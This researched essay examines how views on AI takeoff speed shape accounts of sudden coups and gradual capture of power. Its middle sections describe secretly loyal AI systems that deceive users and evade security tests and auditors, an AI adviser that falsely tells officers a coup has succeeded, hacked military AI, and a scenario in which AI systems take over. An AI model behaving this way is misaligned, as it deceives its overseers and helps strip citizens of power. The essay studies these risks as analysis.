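# How assumptions about the speed of AI progress shape accounts of AI-enabled power grabs

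## What takeoff speed, seizure and capture mean

An AI-enabled power grab is a gain of political power by one person or a small group that advanced AI makes possible, usually because AI systems do work that used to require the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials, analysts and engineers. Some writers on the subject have a coup in mind, while others describe a slow change in which parliaments, courts and ministries stay open but no longer make the real decisions. The two groups often also seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, which may explain some of their disagreement about power.

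Suppose the head of a leading AI company has trained several generations of its models to secretly serve him. The army has bought those models to run its drones, supplies and communications, and its testers found nothing wrong with them. One night, he orders the machines to close the airport and surround the parliament. The few human units near the capital stay in their barracks, and by the weekend he is in power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers-advice organisation, calls this an automated military coup. It also describes other routes to one: an army might openly train its systems to obey a head of state instead of the law, or an outsider might hack many of them at once. A small force could be enough. In several historical coups, a few battalions succeeded because they persuaded everyone else not to intervene.

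80,000 Hours illustrates the drift with a story about an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems in 2029 become as good at AI research as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and lab executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal quietly fails. By 2035 the executives of the two firms could take over the council outright, but they have no reason to, since their systems already draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read.

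Elections can continue while this happens. 80,000 Hours suggests that if AI progresses fast enough, a vote every few years comes too late to influence much. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also loses a selfish reason to look after its voters, because it no longer relies on taxing their work.

The coup is a seizure, in which people deliberately take control in a short, identifiable episode. The Apex story is a case of capture, in which real control over institutions gradually shifts to a few people while the institutions keep their outward form. A seizure has a date, and on that date other people can at least in principle refuse to go along. The takeover in the Apex story has no single date, and a citizen who wanted to resist it would have trouble saying what to resist.

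Capture can be planned or unplanned, so intent doesn't reliably distinguish it from seizure. The Apex executives, for example, cement their position step by step and presumably know it. Seizure and capture are also not mutually exclusive. As 80,000 Hours points out, whoever seizes even a very powerful government may still be far from making every important decision about the future, and a coup can also come last, after power has already become concentrated among a few people.

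### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term has two standard definitions that measure different things.

Much of the case for expecting a quick takeoff rests on a feedback loop called the intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research produces better AI, which does the research faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this idea as a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). While people supply the effort, optimization power grows with budgets and staff. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes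 from the AI itself, so optimization power grows with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, growth is exponential; if it falls, growth is faster still; if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary tool is from crossover. If search becomes 10% faster and Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that did most of the research would speed up the next improvement far more, though perhaps not enough to sustain the loop. 80,000 Hours allows that the loop might never start, or might die out quickly.

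Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length of a takeoff limits which responses are feasible. A country has time to pass and revise laws if takeoff lasts decades, but can rely only on existing safeguards if it lasts an afternoon. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The guide lays out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and expresses doubt that it holds, mainly because it requires crossover to be close, or growth to be explosive even before crossover.

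Measuring a takeoff in clock time requires deciding when it starts and ends, but Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided this problem by using world economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

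Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense, with output doubling in four years, means growth of about 19% a year, several times higher than any rate the world economy has reached in recent decades. Kokotajlo looked for historical cases of faster takeoff, in which output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC output doubled in a thousand years, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand. Between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, it doubled in six thousand years with no record of an earlier doubling in twenty-four thousand, though the estimates for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not meet this test, so it counts as slow.

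*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how quickly AI output can grow in a takeoff that the test counts as slow. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about one eightieth of human output, so the economy had already grown from roughly one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI output tripled every year. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the takeoff counts as fast, because the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output, and AI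 has added only about 50% to the economy over the preceding four years.

So a forecast in which the economy doubles over four years and then doubles again in one year can count as slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, while most legislatures would find it very fast. The words "fast" and "slow" mean little without a time span.

Christiano's test has another drawback when applied to power grabs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI capabilities cause faster growth in world output only after a delay, so a point of no return could come before growth speeds up. A coup of the kind described above needs an army full of capable machines but not a doubled economy.

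### Four quantities under one name

People use "takeoff speed" to mean at least four things: how fast capabilities grow, whether that growth comes in jumps, how large a lead one actor has, and how quickly AI spreads into use. They easily shift from one meaning to another, which seems to cause a good deal of confusion about power grabs.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the rate of progress and jumps in progress as "often run together". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of a jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. Growth can be very rapid without a jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest,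 where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. The comparison is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

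Progress can also include a large discontinuity without being fast over the long run. Suppose a new training method delivers ten years of progress in one release, and improvement then resumes at its old pace. A decade later, AI would still be only ten years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to bring a large discontinuity than other technologies, for which the base rate is extremely low, but it regards the question as open.

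A lead is the gap between the best AI that one actor can use and the best that its rivals can use. Rapid progress does not by itself make the gap wide. In the Apex story, the company sets off an intelligence explosion, but its competitors, some of them in China, begin their own within months, so nobody is far ahead. Conversely, a company could stay two years ahead while the whole field progressed slowly, if it alone had the chips.

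*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of six months in calendar time amounts to five years of progress at the old rate. It does not follow that whoever held such a lead could overpower everyone else.

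Diffusion is the spread of AI into actual use in firms, governments and armed forces, as distinct from its invention. Davidson's 20% and 100% refer to jobs that AI can do, which may differ widely from the jobs that employers have handed over to it. Companies already run some models internally without releasing them, according to 80,000 Hours, and a company that kept its best system to itself for a year would advance the frontier without any diffusion of that system. If progress at the frontier stopped tomorrow, tax offices, hospitals and armies would still go on installing existing systems for years. Both of the opening cases depend on diffusion, since the plotter cannot succeed unless the army has already installed his models, and Apex's influence depends on the council being unable to work without its software.

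All four quantities matter for power partly because technology can accelerate while human brains, election calendars and court schedules do not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his answer to Khrushchev. If everything sped up equally, people included, the same events would only happen sooner, so the paper offers a second version in which the century takes its normal length but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

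Accounts of AI and power fall at different points between seizure and capture. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) focuses on a single project that gains a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, among several "grand challenges" that would arrive in quick succession. An 80,000 Hours profile treats power grabs, concentrated wealth and damage to people's ability to understand events as problems that can reinforce one another. The gradual disempowerment thesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation in each.

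## The view that rapid progress makes a decisive seizure the main danger

People who worry most about a sudden seizure of power usually expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems do most of the research. Their case has six premises:

1. AI takes over the work of AI research.
2. Progress then speeds up.
3. A lead of a few months therefore becomes a large lead in capability.
4. Only a few people can use the most capable systems.
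5. Those few no longer need human helpers to take power or to keep it.
6. They can act before courts, legislatures and rivals respond.

Each premise makes the next more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Apex's rivals, for instance, began their own intelligence explosions within months, so rapid progress left no company far ahead. A company that did get far ahead could still have thousands of employees using its best model, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

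### How a short lead becomes a large one

The argument that a fast takeoff could let one project dominate comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts, whereas if it lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, perhaps with none ever far ahead. In the nuclear, missile and space races Bostrom examined, the gaps ranged from about one month to sixty months, so he expects a typical gap to be longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

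In a takeoff of moderate length, whether the leading project gains a decisive advantage depends heavily on whether progress is even. Bostrom imagines a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with its closest rival six months behind. At an even pace, the rival would be halfway there when the leader finished. But suppose it takes nine months to reach crossover, when AI takes over most of the research, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The rival would then still be three months short of crossover when the leader finished. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though both projects were in takeoff at the same time.

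Rivals can normally keep gaps small by copying the leader. Bostrom accepts this but thinks the effect may fade once a rival is too far behind to use the leader's discoveries, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. A leader could also prevent leaks or sabotage other projects. A project staffed by AI would leak less because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

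*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), cites a more recent forecast by Tom Davidson. He puts a 40% chance on better software alone delivering three years of progress, at the recent rate, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That would be nine times the recent pace. A company four months ahead would then have roughly the advantage that ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a language model released about three years earlier. On this forecast, software would probably deliver a smaller gain, though extra chips or better chip designs would add to the total.

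Even in the fast case, the second company still reaches the leader's level four months later if nobody stops it, so a leader who wants lasting power has to use the advantage before then or find a way to extend it. Davidson and colleagues suggest ways to extend it, such as buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their work. A government that put all AI development into one project could create a lead of many years, with or without an acceleration.

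Paul Christiano took a contrary view in a guest note to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter. He argued that small groups with a new technology rarely dominate others, because they still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined and usually gain more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. But by the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold jump, and Davidson and colleagues mention a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres.

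Christiano also conceded that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. So he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely such a change is. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued from historical analogies that a project could win this kind of advantage in a slower takeoff too, but he later added a note admitting that the argument contained a big mistake. The conclusion might still be true, but it needs a better argument.

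World domination is also much harder to achieve than a coup, which requires only enough force in the capital and an army that doesn't interfere. This is why Davidson and colleagues still see a serious danger when several AI companies are about equally capable, though they think the danger is considerably greater when there is only one.

### Fewer people to persuade

Even dictators, as Davidson and colleagues point out, depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

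In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson explains how military coups get around this problem. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid bloodshed and be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each unit that all the others have already accepted the new regime. They capture the radio station, announce that the generals are with them and wait to see whether anybody objects. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took only 60 soldiers, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten.

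Holding on to power can be harder than seizing it. Davidson describes a Ghanaian junta that eventually handed power to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy and the country could not function without them. With sufficiently capable AI, a junta could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person or small group above the law or any institution. An army could acquire such systems without anyone planning a coup. The head of state is often also commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to insist that military robots follow his orders, and Davidson thinks existing American law might allow it. The alternative is a robot that refuses orders it judges illegal. Many officers would be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgment, and it isn't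 obvious what the machine should do when the president and the courts disagree about the law.

Acceleration makes singular loyalty more likely mainly through military competition. If millions of AI systems are doing weapons research at once, an army that waits a year for a better command structure may be badly outclassed. Generals may then see a coup as a speculative risk compared with losing a war, and deploy AI systems before anyone has properly thought through whom those systems will obey.

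An AI system is secretly loyal if it covertly serves one person or group while appearing to serve its users. According to Davidson and colleagues, developers in 2025 could train AI to deceive its users only in crude, easily discovered ways, and doing so took so much technical work that coworkers would probably have noticed. Automated research removes much of that obstacle, because a chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to do the tampering, with few human engineers left to see it. Each compromised generation could then build the same loyalty into its successor.

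Rapid progress also widens the gap between the company and anyone who inspects its work. An auditor whose tools are six months old may be only slightly behind today, but hopelessly behind during an intelligence explosion. The concern in the report is that outside auditors will have weaker AI and less access than the people they are supposed to check. The report does not claim that concealment will always succeed, since detection methods will improve too, and an auditor with access to the training data might spot the tampering quite easily.

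The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow both across the industry and inside each company. Fewer organisations will be able to afford the largest training runs, and the first to automate its research may leave the others behind. They acknowledge opposing pressures: followers can often reproduce an advance cheaply within a year or two, thieves can steal models, and rising profits attract new developers.

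Many researchers at a company currently need its best model to do their jobs. If AI does those jobs, the company's leaders can keep the best model to themselves, perhaps on security grounds. If progress were nine times faster than it has been recently, a four-month delay in releasing a model to the public would leave outsiders behind by three years of progress at the recent pace. Automation therefore supports two of the six premises, because it speeds up the research and removes the employees who would have known about it.

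The few who kept access could have an enormous workforce. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company might have about 10²³ computer operations a second available by 2030. They divide this by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. The range is too wide for the exact numbers to mean much, but even the low figure would give one executive more analysts, programmers and strategists than almost any government employs.

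### Four routes through military AI

The report describes four ways to turn these advantages into control of armed force. Three of them require the military to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, though not everywhere.

The simplest route to a coup is a flawed command structure. The weapons work as their designers intended, but they give too much weight to one person's orders, and that person orders a coup. A legal pretext might help, because military AI that follows the letter of the law could accept a loophole that human officers would reject. A leader with a powerful AI adviser would be well placed to find such a loophole.

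Secret loyalties allow a plotter to be outside the chain of command, like the company head in the opening example of a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that controlling a tenth of the force would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A cautious designer might well build weapons to stand down when it is unclear who is in charge, but this would help a plotter who needs the rest of the army not to intervene.

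Hacking requires only that machines be vulnerable, whether they are obedient or disloyal. An attacker far ahead in cyber capabilities might find weaknesses in many systems at once, then disable some and take over others. Rapid development could make this easier, because AI designers in a hurry may reuse the same software across most of an army's weapons.

Of the routes to a power grab, a rapid, secret build-up of force depends most on speed, and it is the only one that does not rely on weapons the army already has. Raising a private army has always been slow and visible. Davidson and colleagues argue that one AI project could contribute more intellectual work to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, while robots did the manufacturing. A company could first build ordinary factories for profit, then convert them to make weapons when the government tried to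 break it up. Antitrust cases often take years, so the company might be very different by the time a court ruled. But a weapon designed quickly must still be produced in quantity, so this route works only if the factories can also expand very quickly without arousing suspicion.

A plotter may not need military robots. In another of the report's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior commanders hack it so that it tells the other officers that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters in Singh's account need a radio station to create that impression. An AI adviser can also answer each officer's questions in private, which a radio announcement can't.

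### Project Prometheus

The report combines all three risk factors in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government puts advanced AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As superintelligence approaches, he begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

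Some parts of this story require rapid progress, while others would work just as well over decades.

| Step | Does it need speed? |
|---|---|
| The government centralises AI development under Reeves | No, although fear of a fast-moving rival could prompt the decision |
| AI systems loyal to Reeves replace his researchers | No. They have to be capable of the work, but the change can be gradual |
| Security tests fail to reveal the secret loyalties | Partly. The project must be far ahead of its testers, through acceleration or because it has a monopoly |
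| The military soon fields drones, tanks and communications loyal to Reeves | Yes, in adoption. Otherwise he has to keep the secret for years |
| Robots surround the White House | No further progress, but enough automated forces near the capital |

The plot depends most on its two middle steps, the failed tests and the rapid military adoption. If the project were only slightly ahead of its testers, they would have a reasonable chance of finding the secret loyalties. If the army took fifteen years to install the new systems, Reeves would probably face several presidents, many more inspections and perhaps a successor of his own. The plot would still be possible at a slower pace, but it would have many more chances to fail.

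Reeves also does not start out planning a coup. He wants to keep his technology out of the wrong hands, and each step seems to him a reasonable precaution. Davidson and colleagues think this is typical of the most plausible cases, in which someone first seeks a moderate amount of power and seizes more when the opportunity comes.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, dates a related series of events. A fictional American company called OpenBrain increasingly automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent systems by about the end of the year. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and the AI systems eventually take over. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that its leaders can control, leaving a small committee of company executives and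 government officials in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

Only the second ending puts people in a position to seize power. Their official role already gives them control of the AI, so none of them needs to hack an army or secretly corrupt a model. How they use that control depends a good deal on their own restraint and how closely they watch one another.

Voters would have little say, because OpenBrain's whole acceleration falls between the federal elections of November 2026 and November 2028. A member of Congress who learned of it in the summer of 2027 would have a few months to understand it, persuade colleagues and pass a law.

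Not all the authors expected events to move this quickly. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the authors' forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it. A later start would give governments more time to prepare, but would not necessarily slow the takeoff itself. If AI automated its own research in 2032 and became superintelligent nine months later, Congress would be in much the same position.

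### Why a single episode might deserve the most attention

Holders of this view think a coup deserves special attention largely because it might be permanent. A dictator today can lose power if enough of his generals and officials turn against him, so he has to keep them reasonably content. Davidson and colleagues argue that after an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems loyal to him. A general strike would achieve little if AI did the work. The ruler could also use AI systems to preserve his aims far into the future, so the regime might survive even his death.

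If the country with the best AI were far enough ahead, whoever took control of it in a coup might come to dominate every other state as well. The new ruler would then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, rather than an AI project holding it. Dominating other states requires a much larger lead than the coup itself, and Davidson and colleagues accept that if the new ruler controlled only one state, other countries might still prevent him from entrenching himself forever.

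The other reason is that safeguards may come too late. Societies usually improve them after something has gone wrong, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for slow trial and error. New laws also can't stop a coup that has already succeeded. Davidson and colleagues therefore want protections in place by the time AI can meaningfully help someone plot a coup. For example, they recommend that AI systems refuse to assist with coups and that independent auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. They also recommend that armies buy from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to take over the state.

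Governments might notice the danger and step in. Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor leading projects and nationalise any that seemed close to takeoff, although he thought they might also miss the signs completely. But nationalisation would not necessarily prevent a coup, because it could give a president or a project director the exclusive access that a chief executive had before, as it does in the Prometheus story.

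Davidson and colleagues admit that someone powerful enough to stage a coup might dismantle the safeguards first, but they note that some protections are hard for one person to remove. For example, a president cannot rewrite an AI company's terms of service on his own, and legislators who have gained access to powerful AI will resist losing it. They also suspect that many potential plotters would never look for a way to seize power but might take an opportunity if one arose. If so, fairly modest safeguards could prevent most attempts. They make no claim about how many leaders would try, so their case for giving coups priority rests mainly on how much harm a successful one could do and how long it might last.

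## The view that slow, wide adoption makes gradual capture the main danger

Writers who worry more about gradual capture than about coups think the people who run governments and companies would slowly stop needing citizens. Citizens could then lose most of their power without anyone plotting to take it or commanding enough armed people or machines to seize it.

These writers start by explaining why many modern states treat their citizens fairly well. In a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that democracy spread because of competition between countries, and that moral enlightenment had little to do with it. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. The dependence on other people that restrains a dictator also protects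 ordinary citizens, who have some leverage as long as the state needs them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff its offices.

Suppose a country automates these functions over twenty years. The tax office goes first, because AI makes fewer mistakes than clerks. Companies stop hiring analysts, and the army replaces infantry with drones, which saves soldiers' lives. Political parties would struggle to oppose these steps, because doing so could mean accepting more tax errors or more dead soldiers. By the end, the government raises most of its money from a few AI companies and could keep order without human police. Citizens can still vote, but they have little other leverage over the government.

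### Economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors, gives the most detailed version of this argument. They claim that incremental improvements in AI are enough for people to lose control of their societies, even if no AI system ever plots against anyone. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. AI removes that dependence on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think deliberate steering would then weaken too.

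Wages give people influence over the economy as well as an income, since companies make what people with money want to buy. If AI does most work more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and production shifts towards what AI companies and their owners want, such as chips and power stations. People might still live comfortably while having almost no say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, they could not afford food, because companies with more productive uses for land and energy had outbid them.

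The cultural argument is more speculative. Today people write the songs, sermons and political pamphlets, and other people decide which of them to pass on. An ideology that ruins its followers' lives tends to lose followers eventually. But if AI systems produce most of what people read, and also become the companions they discuss it with, ideas might spread because they hold attention or because other AI systems repeat them, and their effects on people would matter less. The strength of this effect is hard to estimate because nobody has a good measure of how well a culture serves the people in it.

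The state depends on people for its revenue and its everyday operation. A benefits officer can overlook a late form, and a policeman can decide not to arrest a peaceful protester. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) identify automating officials' discretion as one way AI could upset the balance between state power and individual liberty. If software makes these decisions, whoever writes its rules determines the outcome of every case.

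Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only where state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state might become despotic because it can watch and control everyone, or it might lose its legitimacy because private groups with powerful AI get more done than it does. In either case, a few people could end up in charge, whether from inside the government or outside it.

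Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic, cultural and political losses can reinforce one another, which makes a loss in one domain harder to correct through the other two. If wages collapsed, voters could demand a heavy tax on AI profits, but by then AI companies might be paying for most of the state's budget and a good deal of lobbying. Many voters would ask an AI system whether the tax was a good idea, and ministers would worry that imposing it would put the country behind its rivals. The damage can also start with the state. A government that no longer needs skilled workers has less reason to pay for schools, and poorly educated people are less likely to notice what they are losing.

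AI could also make existing faults worse. When a lender profits from confusing its customers, its staff sometimes feel ashamed and explain the fees properly. An AI system told to maximise the lender's revenue might confuse customers much more consistently. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this, because the system would already be doing what the lender told it to do.

### Rule by nobody, or by a few

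*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that may end with no human group in control. A chief executive who insists on understanding every decision runs a slower company than a rival who lets AI decide, and a general who checks each order may lose to one who doesn't. If competition is harsh enough, leaders keep their titles but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this a catastrophe, but it would not be a power grab, because nobody would have gained the power that people lost.

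Much of the argument still applies to capture by a few people. Any small group can run a government more easily if that government doesn't need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, whether or not the group planned it. This is also easier when voters, consumers and journalists can no longer correct one another's failures.

The claim that the people at the top also lose control does not carry over. For a few people to stay in charge, their AI systems must keep obeying them, and competition among them must be mild enough to let them make their own decisions. Three companies with secure market positions might manage this for decades, but thirty companies struggling to survive probably could not. In that case, rule by a few might be a temporary stage that ends with no one in control.

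### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a similar loss of leverage but focuses on the incentives of those who profit from it. Its scenario begins in a large company shaped like a pyramid, with many junior employees at the bottom. When AI first becomes good enough for entry-level work, most companies hire fewer graduates to avoid the embarrassment of layoffs. As the systems improve, companies cut their junior staff, then managers, and eventually everyone below the top executives. A few boards may conclude that their companies perform best with no human employees at all. Drago and Laine call this last step speculative and accept that regulation, unions or sceptical managers could slow the whole process.

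People who hold this view also think AI would change what money can do. A billionaire who wants a scientific breakthrough has trouble buying one today because he usually can't tell which researchers are brilliant, there aren't many of them, and some of the best don't want to work for him. With AI that can do research, he could run as many copies as he can pay for, without having to persuade anyone to work for him. Money would therefore buy results more easily than ever, and talented people without money would lose their main route to influence. Those who were rich when this happened might keep their advantage indefinitely.

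Drago and Laine explain the effect on governments by comparing it to what happens in oil states. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One cause is that a government funded by oil gains little by educating its people. The intelligence curse is the same lack of incentive to invest in people, caused by AI instead of oil, and it affects companies as well as states.

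But oil revenue does not always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource revenues of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly and cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil will normally look after themselves and a small group of allies, and that how much they do for anyone else depends on what they think threatens their rule.

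Oman therefore gives some reason to hope that people would not starve in an automated economy, but less reason to expect that they would keep any power. The sultan provided hospitals for his subjects, but they could not vote him out. If such rulers are generous because they fear unrest, an army of reliable machines would give them less reason to be generous.

Norway is a more encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its democracy remains healthy. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and competent civil service Norway had before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, a long-established democracy might survive an AI boom quite well.

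Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggested another explanation for why Norway stayed democratic in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Norway's government gets a much smaller share of its revenue from oil than the Gulf states do, so perhaps it still needed its other taxpayers. She expects AI to provide practically all revenue eventually, directly or indirectly. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, and Norway's case doesn't show which is right, because the country had both good institutions and a varied tax base. A better test would be an old democracy whose government came to get almost all its revenue from one resource.

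Drago and Laine expect AI to be a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to work the wells, run the ministries and serve in the army, and AI could eventually do all of these jobs. Drago and Laine answer the objection that companies need customers by arguing that states, companies and very rich people could trade with one another in land, energy, computing power and robots. Firms that supply data centres would do very well in such an economy, even as businesses like cafés closed.

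They think the curse will have begun to take hold if taxes on AI companies grow until national budgets resemble those of oil states. For comparison, they report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Large tax revenue from AI would show that governments were losing one reason to listen to voters, though it would not prove that voters had lost influence.

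They present this as the default but not inevitable outcome, and say people could lose power gradually or suddenly. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) also describes a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

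### Elections that no longer decide much

Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish elections, but in the same December 2025 interview she described how elections could continue without mattering much. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates the companies like. Almost nobody has a job, so the candidates compete mainly over who will hand out the most money. Voters are getting richer and don't complain. A few oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide where investment goes and influence what everyone else believes.

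In this story people get a share of the wealth, and Hadshar expects some redistribution. But she worries that a handout is less secure than a wage, because people without jobs can't strike.

Qureshi was not convinced that people need economic value to keep their political rights. Pensioners and the unemployed can vote, and governments pay them a lot of attention. Perhaps people in rich democracies have come to believe that everyone deserves a say. In a blog post she mentioned, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, suggests that such beliefs might survive automation for a long time before fading.

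Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, thinks that rights and welfare rest on workers' economic leverage but would outlast it. Tax rules, welfare offices and charitable habits would keep working for years after full automation, largely because institutions change slowly and the people in them still believe in what they do. His view falls between two more extreme positions. Some people think governments would stop caring about workers soon after they stopped needing them. Others, including Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, expect generosity to grow along with wealth, as it has for centuries.

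The problem begins when those people retire. Leicht argues that redistribution depends on shared experience. Most taxpayers today have had a job, could lose it, and can imagine needing help. If a small class owned everything and most people had never worked, the owners might start to see the rest as freeloaders and wonder why they were paying for them. Cuts would follow, and people who had lost their leverage could not reverse them. Qureshi guessed that this might take about a generation.

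Leicht concedes to the optimists that redistribution kept growing even as armies became smaller and more technical, which should already have made ordinary people less of a threat to their rulers. But he points out that the United States recently slashed its foreign aid, although the programme was cheap and reportedly did a lot of good. That seems a fairly weak precedent, since the people who lost the aid couldn't vote in American elections. Still, it shows that a rich country may cut a payment it can easily afford.

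If Leicht is right about the delay, ten good years after full automation would be only weak evidence that the pessimists were wrong, although voters who saw generous payments and functioning courts would reasonably conclude that they were. Leicht does not expect full automation soon, and he would rather build better institutions than halt AI research. But he wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt, because the damage might be irreparable by the time it was visible.

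### Why no single step sets off an alarm
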